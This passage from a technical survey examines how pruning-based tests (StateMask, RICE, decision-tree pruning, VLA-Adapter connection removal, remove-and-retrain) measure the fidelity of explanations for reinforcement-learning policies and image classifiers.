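$$\min_\theta \left|J(\pi_\theta) - J(\pi)\right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[m_t] \ge c$$

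where π is the original policy, $\pi_\theta$ is the same policy with the mask applied, and J is expected discounted reward. Without the constraint, the network could solve the problem perfectly by masking nothing. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets the minimum share of steps that it must randomise. A step's importance is the probability that the network leaves it alone.

In practice, Cheng and colleagues replaced the constraint with a bonus for masking, and they set its weight to zero in five of their ten games. In those games, the training objective did not rule out masking no steps at all. They tried several weights in Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass, where fidelity changed little and a positive weight increased the share of steps masked.

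The random action is also more disruptive than the one in Pouget and colleagues' experiments, because it always differs from the action the policy chose. In CartPole, which has only two actions, it is always the opposite push.

The objective is for the unmasked decisions to be sufficient to earn the original reward when the agent acts at random elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues compared the masked agent's reward with the original agent's over 500 episodes of each game. The difference averaged 5.17% of the original reward, and ranged from zero in CartPole to 14.98% in the card game DouDizhu. Only two of the games can be placed on a recovery curve, because the paper doesn't show the share of steps masked for the others. That share matters because retaining 95% of the reward is much more impressive when the agent acts at random on most steps than when it does so on a few.

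The paper's monotonicity theorem gives conditions under which an update to the mask network can't widen the gap between the masked agent's reward and the original agent's. Under those conditions, if the original agent earns 10 and the masked agent earns 7, the masked agent must earn between 7 and 13 after the update. The theorem applies only to updates made while the mask is being trained, so a finished ranking's recovery curve can still fall.

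### StateMask: scored by necessity

For the fidelity test, Cheng and colleagues disrupted the steps that the mask network had left alone most often. They used ten games, including CartPole, Pong, Connect 4, StarCraft II and the two robot contests, with 500 episodes per game and three repetitions. K was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the steps. The baselines were EDGE and two rankings that use the agent's value estimates. Value-max ranks a state by the expected reward from that state onwards. LazyMDP ranks it by the gap between the best action and the average one:

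$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_a[Q(s,a)]$$

Graphs from Cheng and colleagues show that StateMask had the highest fidelity in every game at every K. Its lead over EDGE was especially large in DouDizhu and StarCraft II, which they attribute to EDGE's difficulty with long episodes.

The result against LazyMDP is more surprising. If the policy is optimal, LazyMDP's gap is exactly the expected loss from one uniformly random action. With perfect value estimates, LazyMDP should therefore be very hard to beat when the test disrupts a single step. Cheng and colleagues suggest that learned value functions give similar values to neighbouring states, which makes the steps hard to tell apart. The test also usually disrupts several steps in a row, and their combined effect can differ from the sum of the single-step losses.

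The experiment tests StateMask on a different criterion from the one it trains on, so a good result is more informative than the top cluster's success in Levin and Chockler's experiment, which used the same measurement for ranking and testing. A good result suggests that in these games, the agent can't easily do without many of the decisions that suffice to earn the reward. The test is not fully independent of the training, because both use random actions and the same reward.

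The agreement would not hold if decisions were redundant. With A and B, the mask network can meet its goal by keeping either one and masking the other, and the choice is arbitrary. Disrupting only the decision it keeps would not lower the reward, so StateMask would get a poor fidelity score even after solving its training problem perfectly.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a second weakness, which arises when good and bad decisions offset each other. Suppose one decision earns 5 points more than a random action would, and another earns 5 fewer. Masking both leaves the total unchanged, so the network may rate both as unimportant, although disrupting either one alone would change the reward by 5.

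### RICE: a cheaper mask

StateMask has to compare the masked agent's reward with the original's throughout training. *RICE* removes the comparison. It trains the mask network simply to maximise reward, with a small bonus α for every masked step:

$$R'_t = R_t + \alpha m_t$$

The justification uses the performance difference lemma. If a random action is never better on average than the policy's own action in any state, each masked step either lowers the expected reward or leaves it unchanged. Raising the reward under masking is therefore the same as closing its gap with the original reward.

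The assumption fails wherever the policy chooses an action so bad that a random one would be better. Cheng and colleagues had already tested PPOMask, a mask that maximises reward, on four weaker agents. The table shows how far each masked agent's reward differed from the original's.

| Game | StateMask | PPOMask |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2.57% | 3.86% |
| Kick-And-Defend | 5.34% | 7.53% |
| Connect 4 | 3.05% | 5.77% |
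| Breakthrough | 12.89% | 28.57% |

PPOMask also had poor fidelity on these agents. Cheng and colleagues explain that it gains reward by randomising the agent's mistakes, which then look unimportant even though they decided the game.

*RICE* nevertheless reports fidelity similar to StateMask's in eight tasks: four simulated-robot tasks, cryptocurrency mining, network defence, driving and malware modification. Training the mask took 16.8% less time on average, and in the driving task the time fell from about 30 hours to about 25. The policies in these tasks may have been good enough for the assumption to hold approximately, but the earlier results are a reason for caution with weak policies.

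The fidelity test in *RICE* is also better designed. It slides a window of fixed width along the episode and disrupts the window with the highest average importance, so a method whose top-ranked steps are scattered no longer gets a shorter disruption. It includes randomly chosen steps as a baseline, which both mask methods beat in all eight tasks. The size of the lead is shown only in graphs.

### MAGIC-MASK: several agents

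Redundancy is probably common in teams, because one agent can often do what another fails to do. Maliha and Hougen (2025), in *MAGIC-MASK*, extend masking to several agents, each with its own mask network. Each agent shares lists of the states it has masked or found critical, so that the others can explore elsewhere. Unlike StateMask, MAGIC-MASK trains the policies and the masks together, so it doesn't explain an existing policy.

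Maliha and Hougen disrupted the steps each method identified as critical in Connect 4, Pong, DouDizhu and a driving task. Reward fell by 15.0% to 16.2% when MAGIC-MASK chose the steps and by 11.6% to 12.4% when StateMask did. They explain that a larger fall means the method found more important steps. By that explanation, MAGIC-MASK's larger falls are the favourable result, but they then credit it with the "smallest degradation".

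Even on that reading, the comparison is weak evidence about the explanations. MAGIC-MASK also changed the policies, which earned more reward than those trained with the other methods, so the drops in reward were measured on different agents. A policy that depends heavily on a few steps will lose more reward when those steps are disrupted, however good the ranking is. Unlike the fidelity score, the percentages don't adjust for the number of steps disrupted.

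The experiments provide little evidence about redundancy between teammates. In Pong, each agent plays in its own copy of the game, so no agent can cover for another. In a simulated football task, three attackers share one game, and disruption reduced reward by 3.25 points with MAGIC-MASK and 2.00 with the baseline. To detect redundancy, the experimenter would have to disrupt the attackers one at a time and then together, and compare the drops in reward.

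### Replaying single decisions of language agents

In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to language agents, which are language models that use tools such as search to carry out a task. Their agents answer questions by searching for passages, reading them and checking claims. An episode scores 1 if the final answer and the full set of supporting passages are both correct, and 0 otherwise.

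To measure what one decision contributed, they return to the moment before it and restore the state of the tools. They run the agent's chosen action in one branch and a feasible alternative in another, and the same frozen policy finishes both. The expected difference in score is the decision's credit:

$$\Delta(h,a) = Q(h,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a^0 \sim r_h}\left[Q(h,a^0)\right]$$

Here h is the history so far, a is the chosen action, and $r_h$ is the distribution that the alternatives $a^0$ are drawn from. This is almost the same as McNamee and Chockler's causal effect, but it uses plausible alternatives instead of random actions.

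Replaying every decision would take a lot of computation, so Meng and colleagues train a model to predict the credits, replay a random subset, and use the results to correct the predictions. They checked the estimates in an artificial environment small enough to enumerate every possible future. Over 2,000 decision points, the typical error was 0.116 for the predictions alone and 0.067 after correction, on a scale from −1 to 1. The game experiments have no check against exact values.

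The credits are meant for training the agent. On two question-answering benchmarks, the trained agent fully succeeded on 56.71% of questions (HotpotQA) and 36.82% (MuSiQue). These rates are 4.19 and 3.86 percentage points higher than those of an agent trained with the same access to replays but without the correction. The advantage built up over many updates and was too small to distinguish from zero after a single update.

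The analogy with the necessity test holds for one decision at a time. In both cases, the experimenter changes an action, lets the unchanged policy continue, and compares the outcomes. But Meng and colleagues don't rank the decisions in a run and disrupt the top ones, so their results don't show whether such a ranking would be accurate. Each credit also applies to the current policy, which the next round of training will change.

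Single replays also underrate decisions that have backups. If the alternative is a useless search, the agent may search again and still find the passage, so the original search gets little credit. Credit is also near zero when the alternatives are as good as the chosen action, even if the agent had to take one of these actions to succeed. Meng and colleagues accept this because their measure compares actions and isn't meant to show that any of them is necessary.

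### What each test can show

Applying both tests to the same set of decisions gives four possible results.

| | Disrupting the set loses the reward | Disrupting the set costs little |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeping only the set retains the reward** | The set is enough, and the other decisions can't replace it | The set is enough, but the other decisions can replace it |
| **Keeping only the set loses the reward** | The set is needed but incomplete | The set may be unimportant, or part of one of several routes to the reward |

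The last cell is the hardest to interpret. Suppose an agent can succeed by making decisions A and B together or C and D together. A is half of a complete solution, but the agent earns no reward when only A is kept and loses none when only A is disrupted.

The necessity test is poor at revealing necessary decisions that a ranking has left out of its top places. Suppose a ranking for the nine-decision route puts the turn first and the other two necessary decisions last. Permanently replacing the turn with the default removes the whole reward, so the ranking gets a perfect result from its first decision. The recovery curve reveals the omission because it stays at zero until all nine decisions are restored.

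The sufficiency test has the opposite weakness, because other sets of decisions might retain the reward too. A heavily pruned policy can also spend most of a run in off-distribution states, whereas an agent in a necessity test follows its usual course until the disruption begins. The necessity test is therefore better for finding where the policy is vulnerable in normal use. However, its result depends on how well the policy recovers, so an agent that can correct almost any single mistake will seem to have no important decisions.

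## The same test on policy trees, written rules and network connections

Experimenters can also rank and remove parts of a policy other than its decisions. Researchers have cut branches from decision trees and connections from neural networks, and have run written explanations as if they were policies. Some measured only how well the altered policy did its task. Others also measured how often it chose the same action as the original or how often it did something unsafe. Two policies that match on one of these measures can differ widely on another.

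### Cutting branches from a policy tree

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) first copy a neural policy into a decision tree. The neural policy, which they call the teacher, plays many episodes, and a standard algorithm fits a tree to the recorded states and actions. Each internal node compares a feature of the state with a threshold to choose a branch, and each leaf gives an action. The trees can have up to 1,024 leaves, far too many to read, so Ringer and Tokic then shorten them.

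Their main method counts how often the running policy passes through each node and removes the least visited nodes. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that some rarely visited nodes are crucial. They therefore accept a cut only if the shortened tree still earns enough reward when they run it. If $R_{\text{base}}$ is the average reward of the uncut tree and $R_{i-1}$ is that of the last accepted tree, the next tree must earn at least

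$$R_{\min,i} = \min\left(\max\left(R_{i-1} - \Delta,\ \Phi\right),\ \Gamma\right)$$

$$\Delta = \delta\,|R_{\text{base}}|, \qquad \Phi = R_{\text{base}} - (1-\varphi)\,|R_{\text{base}}|, \qquad \Gamma = R_{\text{base}} - \Delta$$

The setting δ determines how much reward one cut may lose, and φ determines a floor, Φ, on the required score throughout the process. A ceiling, Γ, on the required score prevents one unusually good score from making the next cut too hard to pass. Suppose the uncut tree earns 200, δ is 0.1 and φ is 0.6. One cut may then lose 20 points, and the floor is 120. If the previous tree scored 190, the next must score at least 170. If the previous tree scored 210, the ceiling lowers the requirement from 190 to 180. If it scored 130, the floor raises the requirement from 110 to 120.

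The algorithm in the paper's appendix uses a looser rule, min(Φ, R_{i−1} − Δ). In the example, it could replace a tree that scored 130 with one that scored 110, and then that one with one that scored 90, so the reward has no lower limit.

Ringer and Tokic call the check a non-inferiority test. In statistics, such a test has to allow for sampling error, but their check only compares two averages, so a harmful cut can pass if its test episodes happen to go well.

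The problem is visible in their results for LunarLanderContinuous, a simulated spacecraft landing. The table shows some of the steps they list.

| Leaves | Average reward ± standard deviation | Share of teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 121 | 136.8 ± 157.8 | 51.9% |
| 33 | 194.1 ± 119.0 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
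| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 | 63.9% |

The 32-leaf tree outscored the 126-leaf tree by 43 points. If the standard deviations describe single episodes, that gap would need about 65 episodes per tree to reach two standard errors, and Ringer and Tokic don't report how many they ran. The 32-leaf tree also scored noticeably higher than trees of similar size, which suggests some luck. Better evidence that the score rose with pruning is that all five listed trees with 29 to 33 leaves outscored all five with 116 to 126. They saw a similar rise in another task and suggest that pruning had removed overfitted branches.

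They report that this method beat two simpler ones in most tasks. The simpler methods limit the tree's depth or merge branches where one action already dominates, without checking reward along the way. The comparison shows that checking reward helps preserve it. That is useful for building a small policy, but it is little evidence of whether rarely visited nodes are unimportant.

A tree copied from a neural policy may also act differently from it. In LunarLander, a version of the task with a different teacher, the uncut tree averaged 233 points and the teacher only 149. The tree retained 156% of the teacher's reward, so it can't have acted as the teacher does throughout. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the copy earned 5,023 points against the teacher's 8,898. A reader of one of these trees learns how the tree acts, but has to check separately whether the neural policy acts the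 same way.

### Keeping one connection and dropping them all

In *PruneCheck*, Tran Thanh, Doan and colleagues (2026) designed their experiment to deal with noise and misleading scores. They studied VLA-Adapter, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Its makers have released eight trained versions, or checkpoints, one for each of four suites of simulated tasks in each of two releases, the second called Pro.

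In VLA-Adapter, a language model with 24 layers processes the images and the instruction, and a decoder with 24 blocks produces the movements. Each block reads image information from one layer through its own connection. A learned number, the gate, scales the block's attention to that information, but the largest gate doesn't necessarily mark the most important connection.

Tran Thanh and colleagues compare three versions, or arms, of each checkpoint: an unmodified arm, a keep-one arm with a single connection left, and a drop-all arm with none. Every arm starts from the same 150 initial states, 15 for each of 10 tasks, and each episode counts as a success or a failure.

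The drop-all arm corresponds to the starting score on a recovery curve. With only the largest-gate connection of 24 kept, the Pro-Spatial checkpoint solved 115 of 150 states, or 77% of the 149 that the unmodified version solved. The drop-all arm did equally well, so keeping the connection added nothing. Without that baseline, the 77% could have been credited to the connection.

The method of removal also matters, much as the default action does when an experimenter prunes decisions. If a gate is set to zero, the block still receives the average of the image information, so the connection is not fully removed. On two checkpoints, the connection that turned out to be sufficient delivers almost exactly that average anyway, so zeroing its gate would have changed almost nothing and made the connection look unimportant. Tran Thanh and colleagues instead delete the image information from what the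 block can read.

### Testing the difference on identical starts

Because the arms share their starting states, the comparison can ignore every state on which they agree. Let b be the number of states that only the unmodified policy solves and c the number that only the pruned policy solves. If the two policies are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss. The exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven:

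$$p = \min\left(1,\ 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}\right)$$

In the largest comparison, which used 500 states from the Long suite, the unmodified policy solved 465 and the version with one connection solved 459. Only the unmodified policy solved 21 of the states, and only the one-connection version solved 15 (p = 0.41). Both policies ran on the same states, and the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 percentage points. With separate random samples of states, it would have been about 1.7 points, and reaching the same precision would have taken roughly twice as many episodes.

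A large p-value doesn't show that two policies are equally good, so Tran Thanh and colleagues also require that the pruned policy lose no more than 8 points. They acknowledge that their tests with 150 states "bound large effects but do not show equivalence". For example, a pruned policy could fail on 24 states that the original solves and solve 12 that the original doesn't. It would lose 8 points, with p at about 0.07, and would pass even though its outcome had changed on nearly a quarter of the states.

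They also preregistered every robot experiment by writing down a numerical prediction and the result that would refute it before running anything. Each registration included checks on the measurement, and if a check failed, they recorded the prediction as "not tested". One check required new runs of each unmodified checkpoint to come within five successes of the earlier count. The Long checkpoint solved 144 states instead of 138, so they labeled one of its comparisons exploratory.

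Preregistration was most useful when the gate failed. After it failed on three Pro checkpoints, Tran Thanh and colleagues wrote a fallback rule, which was to try the deepest connection next. Because a rule written after the fact will usually fit the cases it was based on, they registered it as a prediction for two of those checkpoints where they had not yet tried the deepest connection. The prediction held on both.

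### Which scores found the sufficient connection

The deepest connection (number 23, counting from zero) is sufficient on all eight checkpoints. The table shows the change in success, in percentage points, when each method's choice is the only connection left.

| Checkpoint | Largest gate | Block Influence | Connection 23 | No connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | −2.0 | −91.3 (exploratory) | −2.0 | −88.0 |
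| Spatial | +2.7 | −81.3 | +2.7 | −76.7 |
| Object | −0.7 | −100.0 | −0.7 | −100.0 |
| Goal | −1.3 | −79.3 | −1.3 | −72.0 |
| Pro-Long | +3.3 | −68.7 | +3.3 | −66.7 |
| Pro-Object | −90.7 | −94.0 | +2.0 | −92.0 |
| Pro-Spatial | −22.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | −22.7 |
| Pro-Goal | −84.7 | +3.3 | +3.3 | −86.7 |

Choosing the largest gate works on five checkpoints. Block Influence, a published score for deciding which layers to remove from a network, works on two. On Object, its choice reduces success from 100% to 0%.

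Block Influence is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, averaged over many examples. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so the score is high when a layer changes its input a great deal, even if the layer produces nothing the decoder uses. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Block Influence because its inventors used it to remove whole layers, while Tran Thanh and colleagues applied it to the connections that read from those layers. They also adapted two versions to the connections, and these worked on five and six checkpoints.

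Offline recovery, a screening measure, is how much of the accuracy in predicting recorded demonstration actions returns when only the connection with the largest gate is kept. It separated the good gate choices from the bad ones on all eight checkpoints, so agreement with recorded actions was a good guide to success here. However, Tran Thanh and colleagues already knew the results when they tested the measure.

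Average success also hides differences between tasks. The connection that Block Influence selected on Pro-Long solved 14 of 15 states in one task and none in four others.

Tran Thanh and colleagues never removed connection 23 while keeping the other 23 connections, so their experiment shows that it is sufficient but not whether it is necessary.

### Why one was enough, and a model where four were not

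On the first-release checkpoints, most of the other connections send the decoder nearly the same signal whatever the camera sees. Tran Thanh and colleagues measured how many independent directions the image information varies in at each layer. The number was typically about 1.1 across the 20 middle blocks, compared with between 11 and 19 at connection 23. They traced the low number to the fourth layer of the language model, which adds a single direction that accounts for 97.3% of the variance. When they removed that direction, the number rose to 9.8.

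Unlike the success rate, this gives a reason why the middle connections are dispensable, but it doesn't cover every case. The connection with the largest gate carries information in about eight directions on Pro-Spatial and about five on Pro-Goal, yet it contributes nothing on its own. Variation can therefore rule a connection out when it is low, but it can't show that the decoder uses what it receives.

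OpenFlamingo-3B, a model that writes captions for images, also reads the image through 24 gated blocks, but it gave the opposite result. The full model scored 83.2 on a standard measure of caption quality, and 5.0 with every gate at zero. The four blocks with the largest gates recovered 16% of the difference, whereas Tran Thanh and colleagues had predicted at least 80%. Removing any single block lowered the score by at most 4.6 points.

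No single block in OpenFlamingo is necessary, and the four highest-ranked blocks are far from sufficient. Testing single blocks for sufficiency or necessity would make each one look minor, although together the blocks account for nearly all of the model's use of the image. A different small set might be sufficient, since Tran Thanh and colleagues did not search for one.

### Running a written explanation as a policy

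In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues summarise a policy's recorded behaviour in sentences of the form "I do this when the position is low and the speed is high". They turn each sentence into a rule that takes the stated action when its condition holds. If several actions share a condition, the rule takes the most frequent one. They check the rules against the recorded actions, and also run them as a policy in the task to measure the reward they obtain.

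The results for MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, show that agreement and reward are different measurements. Terra and colleagues varied the number of levels used to describe each feature from two (low and high) to seven. They measured agreement partly with an F1 score, which combines the share of the rules' choices of an action that are right with the share of recorded uses of that action that the rules reproduce. A reward of −100 means failure, and rewards closer to zero are better.

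| Levels | Accuracy | F1 score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.9 | 60.9 | −69.7 |
| 5 | 91.6 | 86.9 | −68.8 |
| 6 | 90.5 | 86.2 | −81.7 |

Rules with two and five levels earn almost the same reward, but their F1 scores are 26 points apart. Their accuracies are much closer, which would happen if the two-level rules nearly always missed an action that the policy seldom takes. Reward alone would not reveal this omission. Rules with five and six levels have almost equal F1 scores, but the six-level rules do much worse in the task. Terra and colleagues ran only ten episodes for each set of rules, so the smaller differences in reward mean little.

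They also tried the method on a simulated telephone network, where the policy tilts antennas to improve coverage and signal quality. The original policy earned an average reward of 5.54 per step, out of a possible 10. A set of two-level rules earned 5.44, or 98% of that, with an F1 score of 59 for matching the policy's actions. A set of six-level rules, adjusted to agree better with the policy, raised the F1 score to 71 but earned only 5.05. Although the two-level rules earned nearly as much as the policy, they struck a different balance, improving coverage slightly and giving up more signal quality in return.

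Rules can agree with most of a policy's actions and still earn little reward, because an agreement score counts every recorded step equally, while reward depends much more on some steps than on others. Rules for CartPole agreed with about 73% of the recorded actions but earned only 17% of the best score, which Terra and colleagues attribute to wrong actions in a few critical states. If the aim is to explain what the policy does, though, misdescribing an action that barely affects reward is still an error.

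### Safety is another measurement

Reward often leaves out things people care about. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, remove weights or input features from a trained network and calculate how this changes the probability of a safety-related event. They use model checking, which computes exact probabilities by working through every state the policy can reach. This requires a complete mathematical model of the task but has no sampling error.

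The effect of removing one input depended heavily on the task. In a collision-avoidance task, the probability of avoiding a collision fell from 0.68 to 0.25 when the network lost its x-coordinate input. In a taxi task, the probability of completing two jobs stayed at 1 when the network lost one coordinate of the passenger's location. Gross and Spieker don't report reward after these cuts, so their results don't show whether it would have followed the same pattern.

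*Don't Run with Scissors* (Jabbour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured both the success and the safety of robot policies after some of their weights were removed. It tested two methods for choosing the weights on a walking robot that follows directions through buildings. Both methods reduced success from 43% to 0%, but the robot collided with something in 100% of episodes with one method and in 46% with the other.

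The result was less certain for policies that had kept part of their success. Two versions of the walking-robot policy succeeded in 23% and 25% of episodes, and their unsafe rates were 2 and 12 points above the original's. With 100 scenes per version, the 10-point gap between their unsafe rates is only about one and a half standard errors, assuming independent samples.

A policy's robustness to disturbed inputs can also improve while its reward falls. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that setting weights to zero can't worsen a certain guaranteed bound on how much an attacker can harm a policy by altering its observations. A network with every weight at zero ignores its observations, so an attacker could not change its action by altering them, but the network would be useless for most tasks.

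### Identical behaviour can still hide a difference

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks to copy the same expert taxi driver, each from a different random start. Using model checking, they found that 82 networks acted identically in every state they could reach and always completed five jobs, so their reward and safety were also the same. Yet a standard method for ranking input features gave different rankings for many of these 82. For example, fuel level was second in some rankings and third in others.

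Gross and colleagues tested five of these networks with more jobs than the expert's task had included. At seven jobs, the networks' probabilities of success were 0, 1, 0, 0.18 and 0.94. They had behaved identically in the shorter task but differed in states that none of them reached during it. The differences in their feature rankings may therefore have been meaningful, although this test doesn't show that the rankings predicted which networks would fail.

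Rankings of decisions can have the same problem. If some of the restored states are off-distribution, a pruned policy's reward depends partly on what the original network does in those states. Two policies that behave identically when unaltered could therefore have different recovery curves.

### What rankings of decisions could borrow

Identical starting states are the easiest feature to carry over. Someone comparing two rankings could run both pruned policies from the same starts and analyse the difference for each start. If the two policies' scores have equal spread and a correlation of ρ, the number of episodes needed for a given precision is multiplied by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 would halve it. McNemar's test applies when each episode either succeeds or fails, as it can in MiniGrid. Atari scores would need another paired method, such as the paired bootstrap in Tran Thanh and colleagues'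 software, which repeatedly resamples the matched results.

Preregistration would help because the pruning test leaves many choices to the experimenter. Before computing any curve, the experimenter could fix the default action, the grouping of states, the scoring formula, the share of states to restore, and the largest loss of reward that still counts as a success. If a result prompted a change of plan, the experimenter would need to confirm it on a new game or a newly trained policy.

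The keep-one arm is harder to transfer to ranked states. Testing each of 24 connections alone is feasible, but a policy may have thousands of ranked states, and one decision is seldom enough to earn any reward. The natural equivalent is to restore a fixed group of top-ranked decisions and compare the reward with that from restoring nothing. Ringer and Tokic's rule for accepting cuts works for finding a small policy, but using it to judge a ranking would be circular because it discards any cut that lowers the measured reward.

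The experimenter could easily record how often the pruned policy and the original choose the same action, since the original network is still available and can be run on every state the pruned policy visits. In the nine-decision example, the two agree on every step, even though the original's decisions are restored in only three states. A pruned policy that earned the same reward while disagreeing on most steps would be doing the task another way. Its curve might look equally good but would be weak evidence about how the original policy succeeds. The experimenter could also log collisions and other unsafe events.

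For small tasks, model checking could replace sampled episodes. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, did something similar with a policy that orders blood platelets for hospitals. Gross changed every order of 14 units to one of 6, left the policy's other actions unchanged, and recalculated the risks of running out and of overfilling the store, both of which barely changed. The full model had about 1.7 million states, but the calculation was manageable because the unaltered policy could reach only about 5,200 of them. The same approach could give the exact reward of a pruned policy in a small grid world, so no rise or fall in its recovery curve would be due to sampling noise. If the default were "repeat the previous action", the model's state would also have to include the previous action.

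## What retraining would change

A pruned policy can lose reward because the default action replaced a decision that mattered, or because it led the agent into a situation the original policy never learned to handle. The pruning test can't distinguish these two causes. Researchers who test explanations of image classifiers by deleting parts of images had the same problem earlier, and some retrained the model after each deletion. Retraining a pruned policy would remove much of the problem, but the result would then reflect the task more than the original policy.

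### A loss with two possible causes

Suppose an agent in the earlier MiniGrid task normally walks nine steps to its goal, passing an open doorway, but the default action once takes it through the doorway into a side room. An agent that could find its way out would lose six steps and earn 0.958 instead of 0.975. But this policy never saw the room in training and happens to make the agent spin on the spot there, so it earns nothing. The decision to walk past the doorway therefore looks essential, though it could look trivial with a different policy that acts identically on every ordinary run.

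The loss formula charges each default action d in state s a cost of $V^\pi(s) - Q^\pi(s,d)$. Let $Q^*(s,d)$ be the expected return from taking d once and then acting as well as possible. The cost then splits in two:

$$V^\pi(s) - Q^\pi(s,d) = \left[V^\pi(s) - Q^*(s,d)\right] + \left[Q^*(s,d) - Q^\pi(s,d)\right]$$

The first bracket is the reward an agent would lose by taking the default if it then recovered perfectly. The second is the reward lost because the original policy fails to recover. At the doorway they are 0.017 and 0.958, and the pruning test measures only their sum.

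Both parts are real losses for this agent. The second misleads only readers who take a high rank to mean that the decision itself was valuable, when the policy cannot act effectively on the other side of the door.

### How far mutant runs answer the objection

Pouget and colleagues point out that mutant runs also visit off-distribution states, so the ranking includes them. They consider these states especially important for understanding how a policy behaves in unfamiliar parts of its environment. If the policy's action in the side room gets the agent out, that state should rank high and the experimenter will restore the action early. If the action is useless, the state should rank low.

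Ranking a state does not train the network to act well in it. The side room also affects the doorway's score. Mutant runs that take the default action at the doorway tend to fail because the policy can't get out of the room, which is the disputed reason for the doorway's high rank. A heavily pruned policy also strays further than the mutant runs do, as it did in Boxing, where most of the states it visited had no rank.

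### Deleting pixels and training again

The older dispute concerns image classifiers. To test an explanation that ranks pixels, researchers deleted the top-ranked pixels and measured how much the classifier's accuracy fell. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that a classifier may fail on images with missing pixels simply because it never saw any in training.

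Their alternative, remove and retrain, replaces the top-ranked pixels with an average colour in every training and test image, then trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. If accuracy still falls, the cause is more likely to be the lost information than the strangeness of the altered images. They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image collections, replacing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each condition.

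On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the original network classified 76.68% of intact images correctly. Deleting a random 90% of pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the images were unfamiliar to the original network.

Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they deleted useless features, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had deleted all 12 useless features.

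After retraining, three widely used ranking methods did no better than a random order on the photographs, although they had seemed to work without retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, did far better than random.

In an appendix, Hooker and colleagues report the version of their test closest to policy pruning, in which they kept the top-ranked pixels, deleted the rest and retrained the network. The results hardly differed between ranking methods. A retrained network may be able to manage with almost any tenth of the pixels, which would explain this result, and retrained policies might be just as hard to tell apart.

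### A different model with new clues

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the explanation. They argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

The argument is weaker when accuracy doesn't fall. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original network uses only the first. Deleting that feature ruins the original network, but a retrained one uses the second. Hooker and colleagues suggest deleting more and more features and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. This would show that some features were redundant, but not which of them the original network had used. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the same distinction, describing deletion without retraining as a measure of the particular model, and remove and retrain as more of a sign that a method has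 found the key features of the dataset.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) observes that a retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if an explanation always deletes the bird, the network can learn to recognize the bird from the shape of the hole.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that a ranking can score well while containing no information about the model. In a version of its counterexample, an image has two random pixels and its correct label depends only on the first. An explanation that selects whichever pixel a model relies on will sometimes select the second, and deleting the second pixel leaves the label easy to learn. A rule that always selects the first pixel, regardless of the model, gets a perfect score.

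They found a similar effect in real images. In the 2026 workshop version of their paper, they blurred the rankings with two standard filters that don't use the model, so the blurring can't add information about it. The remove-and-retrain score still improved in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 76 with the other. Under ROAD, a variant meant to reduce the clues from missing pixels, the score improved in 76 and 78 of the 81. Blurring makes the deleted pixels clump together, and a clump can hide a whole object. On a collection of bird photographs, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy with a random half of the pixels deleted, but only 28% with one random rectangle of the same area deleted.

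### Why unfamiliar inputs matter even without retraining

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, question the usual reason for retraining. They argue that when a fixed model's confidence drops after an experimenter replaces some features, the replacement unambiguously caused the drop. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar to the model means asking about a different model.

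People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data, but the model's response to unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on its starting weights and the random seed used in training. Suppose a language model learns to judge the sentiment of single words, and an experimenter tests it by replacing the word with a blank marker. The model never saw that marker while learning the task, so nothing in the task's data determined its answer.

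The same concern applies to policies, such as the taxi-driving networks that acted alike until they met unfamiliar states.

Hase and colleagues address this by training the model on altered inputs from the beginning. They add a copy of each training text with most of its words removed at random, so that such texts resemble the training data. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

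Retraining also made explanations look worse. On one dataset of sentence pairs, a random search easily found small sets of words that preserved an ordinary model's full confidence. In the models trained on altered texts, confidence fell by about 15 points even with the best sets the search found. Hase and colleagues explain that a model's confidence is easier to push to an extreme when the input is unfamiliar. A method that searches for states that preserve reward, as clustering does, could likewise score better because of how the policy happens to behave in unfamiliar states.

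### One surrogate for every explanation

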